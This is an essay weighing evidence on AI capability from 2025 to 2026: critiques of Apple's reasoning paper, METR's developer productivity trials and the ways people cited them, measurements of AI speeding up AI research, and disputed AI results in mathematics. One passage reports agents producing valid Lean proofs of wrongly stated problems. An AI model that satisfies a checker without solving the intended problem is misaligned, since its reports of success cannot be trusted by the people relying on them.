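"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", a reply to Apple's paper, uses a formula for token use that assumes models had to write out the full list of moves at every step. Apple's prompt required the list only once, in the final answer. By the formula, seven disks would take about 81,000 tokens, more than Claude was allowed, yet Claude often solved seven disks. The reply also misapplies the formula, giving Claude's maximum as seven or eight disks when the formula gives six. It asserts that models got zero for correctly recognizing that a puzzle was impossible, but doesn't show a model that did so.

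"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", a reply to Apple's paper, includes one experiment, which asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did very well in a small number of trials, which confirms that they knew the algorithm. But copies of that program are all over the internet, and writing it does not show that a model can carry out the steps.

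In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the rebuttal an "error-ridden joke" and concluded that the Apple paper still looked basically correct. He was right about the errors, and the enthusiasts who shared the rebuttal clearly hadn't checked its arithmetic. The rebuttal may have been a joke, but its objection that River Crossing is impossible with six pairs and a three-seat boat was correct, and Chan had made the same objection seriously.

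### Later tests

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers in Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one had ended. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress. The researchers inferred that the models have a real weakness beyond the output limit. Their result is evidence against output length as the explanation, but compounding errors could still explain the failures, since one bad move in any of the short answers still ruined the attempt.

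The River Crossing results were very different when the tests included only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, and it had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles, including the three-pair version that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It struggled most with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

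A third group, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), tested execution by itself in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then told them which words' numbers to look up and add to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this part of the study fell below 50% accuracy within 15 rounds.

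Sukhareva had objected to the compounding argument, arguing that later moves get easier once a solver has found the pattern. Sinha and colleagues found the reverse in models that answered without reasoning, which made more mistakes at each step as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted errors into the record of each model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less prone to this. The reasoning models they tested did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

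The researchers also measured how many steps a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six when it had to answer at once, while R1 managed more than 100. Apple had compared the same two models. Writing out the steps made a large difference, whatever one calls the process. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, reached 2,176.

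Under the simple assumption of independent errors, the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 80%, Gemini's 120 steps correspond to about 99.8% accuracy per step, and GPT-5's 2,176 steps to about 99.99%. An improvement of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step therefore lets GPT-5 complete a task 18 times as long. If each step were as hard as moving a disk in Tower of Hanoi, Gemini would fall just short of the 127 moves needed for seven disks, and GPT-5 could make the 2,047 moves needed for 11. The comparison is loose because the numbers in a sum can be added in any order, while Tower of Hanoi moves must be made in sequence.

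Such a gain within months makes a fundamental barrier at eight disks unlikely. But the models Apple tested also failed on solvable puzzles well within their limits, and some of those failures look like a lack of general skill. Chan, one of the paper's harshest critics, noticed that models did much better at River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used a traditional name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that they remembered the solution. Chan considers this the best argument for the paper, and it is stronger evidence of memorization than anything in Hassid's post.

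Marcus's practical warning that language models are no substitute for ordinary algorithms is also correct. At 2,176 steps, GPT-5 still failed up to one time in five on a task that a few lines of code would do perfectly, although it could also have written that code.

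## METR's trial of programmers' speed with AI, 2025 to 2026

Apple's paper, published in June 2025, tested models working alone on puzzles. In July, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, published an experiment on how much AI helps people at work. Programmers who used AI took 19% longer to finish their tasks. Some people still quoted that figure as current in 2026, when programmers were using very different tools.

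### How METR ran the trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.

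Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes people made. AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. METR avoided this by defining the tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, then measuring how long each took.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

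Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed the saving had been 20%. AI had actually increased their time by about 19%. Economics experts had predicted an average saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The confidence interval for the added time, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it can't show whether the slowdown was trivial or severe.

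Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR looked into 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their own projects and the size of those projects. It found evidence against six others, such as cheating or the use of outdated models. The other ten remained unclear, including the possibility that people who rely heavily on AI were less likely to sign up.

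Becker and colleagues also cautioned that the result does not imply that the AI tools of early 2025 were useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same people on the same projects. They said it is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that even the existing models might have helped if people had used them better. The researchers already had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, although it tended to leave out tests or documentation.

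### The follow-up of February 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR published the estimates, which appear here beside the original one:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning (10 people) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
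| Late 2025, new (47 people) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR also warned that the estimates were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some refused to join the study because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

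This reluctance makes AI look less useful than it is, because the coin toss, though still fair, only covers tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only 14% on the remaining seven.

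METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more of a speedup than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

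People may also refuse to work without AI because it makes the work less tiring, even if the work goes no faster. Some developers in the first trial said that working with AI took less effort. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that tend to produce a high estimate.

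### How people cited the 19%

Two months after the update, *METR's February 2026 Update* (Moon, 2026), a post on a small blog, said that developers were "still 19% slower" and that METR's headline finding had not changed. METR had not reported this. The post presented an old result as new, although METR's new estimate for the returning developers suggested that AI sped them up. The post also described a comparison with other developers who had no AI, but in METR's trial the same people worked both with and without it.

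People can also leave out details without trying to win an argument. In Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), a blogger who came across METR's February update months late wanted to pass it on. The blogger remembered that the original study was "all over the place" and described it as a finding about developers who used AI tools, without mentioning that they worked on familiar projects with early-2025 models.

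By April 2026, a post on Dubach's personal site emphasized the 39-point gap between the 20% time saving that developers believed they had made and the 19% slowdown that METR measured. The post identified the developers correctly, but set the result beside surveys in which around nine in ten developers of all kinds used AI tools. By June, Dubach had added the follow-up with both intervals and written that the slowdown was a valid finding for its setting but "not a current verdict on experienced developers generally".

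Enthusiasts also misused the follow-up. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Those posts cited the more favorable of two estimates and left out METR's warning that neither was reliable.

Until February 2026, it was fair to cite the 19% slowdown as the best experimental evidence on experienced developers, provided one specified the developers and tools studied. Since then, citing it as evidence about current AI without mentioning the follow-up has been selective.

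### The claim that 95% of company AI projects fail

In August 2025 a second discouraging statistic spread, that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. It came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit.

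The 95% refers to AI tools built for a specific task. About 60% of the organizations had considered such a tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. Most of the 95% had never run a pilot, and about one in four of the organizations that ran one succeeded. The wording of the report's summary added to the confusion, because it also applied the 5% to pilots. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, and about 40% of organizations had deployed them. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI accounts for their jobs, and any savings from that would hardly show up in a company's accounts of its official projects.

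The 95% figure was much weaker evidence than METR's 19% from the start. METR measured a defined outcome in a randomized experiment, though readers drew broader conclusions than the result supported. Challapally and colleagues relied on what a convenience sample of people told them. Their report still gives some reason to think many companies had gained little from their custom AI tools by mid-2025. But a company can fail to profit from a capable model because it chose the wrong project or never changed how its staff work, so neither number is strong evidence about what AI can do.

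### What programmers believe about their own speed

METR's first trial also found that experienced programmers could use AI for many hours and still be wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. That finding has held up better than the 19% slowdown, and it counts against enthusiasts too, because anyone who reports that AI has doubled their output could be making the same mistake.

Anthropic reported that its heaviest AI users felt about twice as productive at the median and more than three times as productive on average. A commenter in *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, did not believe this, citing the METR trial's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR made a similar point in a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report. It wrote that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's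 own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR again treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

The trial is a reason to doubt such a number, but not to replace it with zero. The developers in the 2025 trial took about one and a half times as long as they thought they had. An error of the same size would reduce a twelvefold gain to an eightfold one. Nobody knows whether the error would be that size for these employees, who use much better tools in a different way.

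Even an accurate self-report would not show how much faster the company is moving. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. People may also spend the saved time on tasks that were not worth doing before. METR therefore asked separately about gains in speed and gains in the value of the work in its May 2026 survey of AI use.

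### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Many people care more about whether AI speeds up AI research than about whether it speeds up programmers in general, because progress in AI could then lead to faster progress. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues judged that AI was already doing significant parts of AI research but that it was unclear how much this accelerated progress. AI companies do not report the acceleration systematically. Two detailed assessments, each of a single company, appeared that autumn, and they seem to disagree.

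Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from choosing an idea to finishing a better model. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its models' progress on an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month since, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

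In an assessment published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR used an index of many benchmarks and had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It also examined internal data on how efficiently the company trains models and interviewed about 15 key staff. Overall, METR judged more cautiously that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

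DeepMind's index was rising 1.3 times as fast as before, at the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic. With only about six months of new data, DeepMind could not tell whether this acceleration was real or due to chance, but "not significant" does not mean DeepMind found no acceleration. The speedup may also differ between the two companies, since they have different models and their staff may use them differently. Critics who cite only DeepMind and enthusiasts who cite only Anthropic each leave out half of the best available evidence.

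The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much AI speeds up the work. The share was more than 75% at DeepMind, and Anthropic had put its own at 80% in May, yet the measured accelerations are quite different. People at DeepMind still had to correct or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the company's figure for AI-written code practically meaningless because AI now influences all of it.

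Google's leaders have made different claims about self-improvement. Pichai said in October that the company was still "pretty far from the end state", while the co-founder Sergey Brin said it was getting onto the "treadmill". Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited advances in self-improvement for the company's faster model development. Some of these claims may reflect newer models than the October report covered. But they are executives' impressions, and METR's trial gives reason to discount such impressions.

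Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of the weaknesses that METR acknowledged in its assessment. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about this estimate, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

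Zvi concedes that, judging only by released models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but nobody outside Anthropic can test them. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

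Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raised the redactions and noted that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. The redactions are a good reason to trust the estimate less, but "commissioned" could mislead readers into thinking that Anthropic paid for the result. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. According to Zvi, METR's researchers had not expected this result. They also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

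## AI results in mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Anyone with the right training can check a published proof, unlike the data Anthropic redacted, which only Anthropic can check. Mathematics is therefore a good place to test what critics say about AI, and in the first dispute the critics were right.

### Answers that were already in the literature

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, runs a website that records which are still open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University began browsing the site one evening in October 2025. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then had GPT-5 search for papers on the open problems.

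Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post. The critics could cite those papers as direct evidence that GPT-5 had not solved the problems, though its literature search was useful.

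After that, "it was in the literature" was a reasonable first guess about any AI result, but each case still had to be checked. In January 2026, Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reported that 15 Erdős problems had been moved from open to solved since Christmas, and that AI was credited in 11 of the solutions. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, separately counted eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself and six more on which it had found and extended earlier research. By his count, the literature therefore explained part of AI's success on only six of the 14 problems.

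### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one inch apart when n points are drawn on a sheet of paper. A straight row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found a grid that eventually gives more pairs than any fixed multiple of n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

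The model found an infinite family of arrangements that break this limit, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. That month, The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. People improved the result within weeks and used related techniques on other important problems.

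This time nobody found the answer in an old paper. Bloom, who read the model's full output, thought the model had succeeded partly because most experts believed Erdős and had tried to prove the conjecture. He wrote that AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* includes comments from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who said that mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and rewritten it as a shorter proof, which means they edited an idea that the model had found.

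The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raised a better objection, though its subtitle called its own doubts "100% pure human copium". OpenAI had not shown that older models would fail at the problem, and a mathematician had already gotten ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. This is a good reason to doubt that the internal model was a great leap, but not to doubt AI in general, since a product already on sale could do the same mathematics. Reproducing a result is also easier than finding it, because the person asking already knows that the conjecture is false. A fair comparison would give both models the same open problems.

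### The Jacobian conjecture and brute force

The next famous conjecture to be settled, in July, was the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939. It concerns functions that turn several numbers into equally many new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It gives a condition under which another function of this kind can recover the input from the output. With one variable, a polynomial whose slope is constant and nonzero is a straight line, so it can always be reversed. The conjecture extends this to more variables by replacing the slope with the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, the function can be reversed if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero.

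Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the company's model Fable, which had worked on it during the World Cup final. A friend had asked about the problem, and the human contribution was small. The counterexample is easy to check, because a computer can calculate the determinant in moments, and two inputs that give the same output show that the function can't be reversed.

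The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines. People made the same brute-force argument about Deep Blue, and it was mostly true in that case.

Brute-force search is a much less plausible explanation here. Three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the fifth degree, have a total of 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^168 combinations, or about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine would have to use mathematical insight to narrow the search before starting it. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely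 quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Records of how Fable reached the answer would show how much searching it did.

### How many problems did the model try?

On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus called the model amazing but quoted Ernest Davis, who wanted to know how many problems OpenAI had tried. For Davis, solving ten out of ten random conjectures would be astonishing, and ten out of 50 hand-picked ones would be impressive but less so. If Astra had failed on 11,000 others, people could learn a lot about its limits from those failures.

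Soon afterward, Alpöge used Fable to replicate about half of Astra's results within a day. In *Two critical updates re*, Marcus suggested that OpenAI's real advance might have been finding which open problems suited a certain kind of search, after which many systems could solve them. This is a proper alternative explanation because it can be tested. If it is right, problems that people chose in advance for their importance should have held out longer than problems chosen because they suited the search.

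In *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, The Decoder wrote in August that the remaining Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans. AI had also solved none of the problems in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's set of open problems. Davis observed that mathematicians had solved 14 of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, and said that Astra's results were far below that level.

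### Navier–Stokes and the October release

OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. The prize question is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow always stays smooth or can break down. An internal model solved it in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

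This result revived the suspicion that the model had started from somebody else's answer. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI denied it. Older papers can't settle the dispute because the work was unpublished. Only records of what the model had access to would settle it, and OpenAI holds them. The proof is valid either way, so the dispute is about who deserves credit and how much the model did alone.

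Lean is limited as evidence because it guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to confirm that this is the intended statement. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where agents sometimes produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes differed from the one in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two separate proofs.

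On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that most results came from a standard prompt that told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open.

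A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. One had a sign error in its central argument, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 more. That makes 17 of 722 papers, or 2.4%, which is a minimum because few people had had time to read them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. His criticism of the writing was fair, but a badly written proof can still be correct.

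Other mathematicians saw originality as well as patience in the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his own tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative. This is better evidence of originality than a general impression, because Sauer knew exactly where the idea came from and how far the model had taken it.

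Some of the opposition concerned how OpenAI published the proofs rather than whether they were correct. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Tao shared the statement, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*. Others objected that the results had no practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, acknowledged knowing of no direct application but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

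### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking paper in the October release was about the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of what is now called the zeta function all lie on a single line. If he was right, the formula is never off by more than about x^(1/2). OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, in which the error is at most about x^(7/8).

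There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in that count to about 10^21, and the full hypothesis limits it to about 10^12, a billion times smaller.

On November 20 Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account of the work at length. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right place to try them. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. The collaboration can't show that Claude would have proved the hypothesis alone, but Alpöge gives Claude most of the credit for the last part of the work.

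The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of proofs, and the organization that develops Lean declared their "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On the day of the announcement, a writer on X claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof, and she kept insisting that it failed even after the Lean experts had confirmed it. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared her claims. Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, writes that Marcus took the critic's side and helped spread them. Singal also found that she had misstated her academic position, but her objection fails regardless of her credentials. Overturning a proof that Lean accepts requires showing either that the Lean statement is not the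 Riemann hypothesis or that Lean has a bug, and nobody has shown either.

The proof is also strong evidence against the idea that companies were only solving problems that suited their models. Mowshowitz points out that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. It is part of Hilbert's eighth problem, so it is also in the class where Davis had placed none of Astra's results. Davis had written in August that translating human mathematics into Lean did not seem close to being solved, and that it was safe to say no AI system could do this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude and Alpöge were translating their own argument rather than someone else's, but their 17-million-line translation three months later makes his doubt look badly out of date.

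Tao was surprised too. About five weeks before the announcement, he had said that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". Mowshowitz reproduces the remark from a list of failed predictions. But in December 2025 Tao had told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones.

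### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

After the unit distance and Jacobian results, someone could reasonably have thought that AI was good only at disproving conjectures, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general statement and a proof has to cover every case. The Riemann proof was the clearest exception, but another famous result, announced on December 2, was also a counterexample.

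It settled the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators. An operator is a rule that transforms one vector into another while respecting addition and scaling. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every operator has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the single point at the center and the whole space. The answer is yes in a space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, if the coordinates can be complex numbers. The open question was about operators on Hilbert space, a version with infinitely many dimensions, that never stretch a vector by more than some fixed factor.

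An internal Anthropic model constructed an operator with no such subspace. The company posted a five-page paper signed by Claude, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The model had to describe an infinite object and then prove that no closed subspace of any kind worked, so it could not have found the counterexample by running through a list. The unit distance result also needed a proof that covered an infinite family. Calling a result a counterexample therefore does not show that it was easy to find.

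Checking whether AI leans toward counterexamples requires counting all its results, including those that got little attention. In the October release, Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. Small numbers could account for the gap. With 60 AI results, for example, a share of 20% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. These counts don't show that AI produces a smaller share of counterexamples than people do, but they are strong evidence against the claim that AI finds little else.

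In the same analysis, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. This has the advantage that no enthusiast or critic picks the list by hand, but mentions measure fame, which is different from difficulty or importance. A problem in a large field collects more mentions than an equally deep one in a small field. So does a conjecture that other researchers assume in their own theorems, as many did with the Riemann hypothesis. Well-known problems may also be related, in which case one new idea can settle several, and 32 solutions need not mean 32 separate breakthroughs. And companies aim their models at famous problems, so the rate among the top 100 probably exceeds the rate in mathematics as a whole.

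Another ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), uses language models to compare problems by importance and states that the result is not an expert consensus. The October release alone included apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems. It would be strange to rely on AI to judge the importance of AI results, but mentions by human authors support the same conclusion. Neither ranking is precise enough to show whether the rate of solving famous problems rose tenfold or twentyfold, but both would have to be wildly wrong for it to have stayed flat.

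### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Within a day of the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had not explained its procedure, the model's design or its training, and that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate. He wrote that the system could be a real step toward AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality at all.

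He was wrong about the failure rate, at least broadly. OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues found this "insanely impressive", though well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. But OpenAI did not say which 3,600 or so problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland has asked the company to publish a list, which would show whether the model fails at random or in particular fields. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results.

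People can accept a correct proof without the missing information about how the model works and how often it fails. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results such as the unit distance disproof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Predicting what the model will do next, or whether its skill extends beyond mathematics, does require that information.

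Marcus's complaint is strongest when a company publishes no proof. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Outsiders could not check the proof, so suspending judgment was the only reasonable response.

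### Is mathematics a special case?

In August Marcus had explained why he thought success in mathematics would not spread as far as people hoped. Computers can verify proofs and produce any number of correct examples for training, but they can't verify a military strategy in the same way or simulate the open-ended world. Newport compared OpenAI to a drunk looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

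Marcus accepts the results and predicts where similar ones should be scarce, which is a much better argument than saying that the results don't count. He can also show that he didn't invent it for the occasion, since he says he has made the point about checkable fields since at least January 2025 and that he and Davis said something similar about Go in 2019. But the argument fits poorly with his reply to Newton, in which he listed mathematical reasoning among AI's unsolved weaknesses.

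Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, attacked the "neverending shell game" of people who deny that AI will do something and then, once it has, say that nobody ever denied it. He named no one, so readers can't check the charge. It fits anyone who first said that AI couldn't solve open problems and now says that solving them proves nothing, but not someone who said all along that AI would solve checkable problems first.

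The evidence so far supports a gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In METR's November tests, models did badly on work that computers can't easily score. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and notes that physics ultimately depends on experiments. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call the gap a "growing chasm". They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so they can't fairly be cited as saying that progress has stopped.

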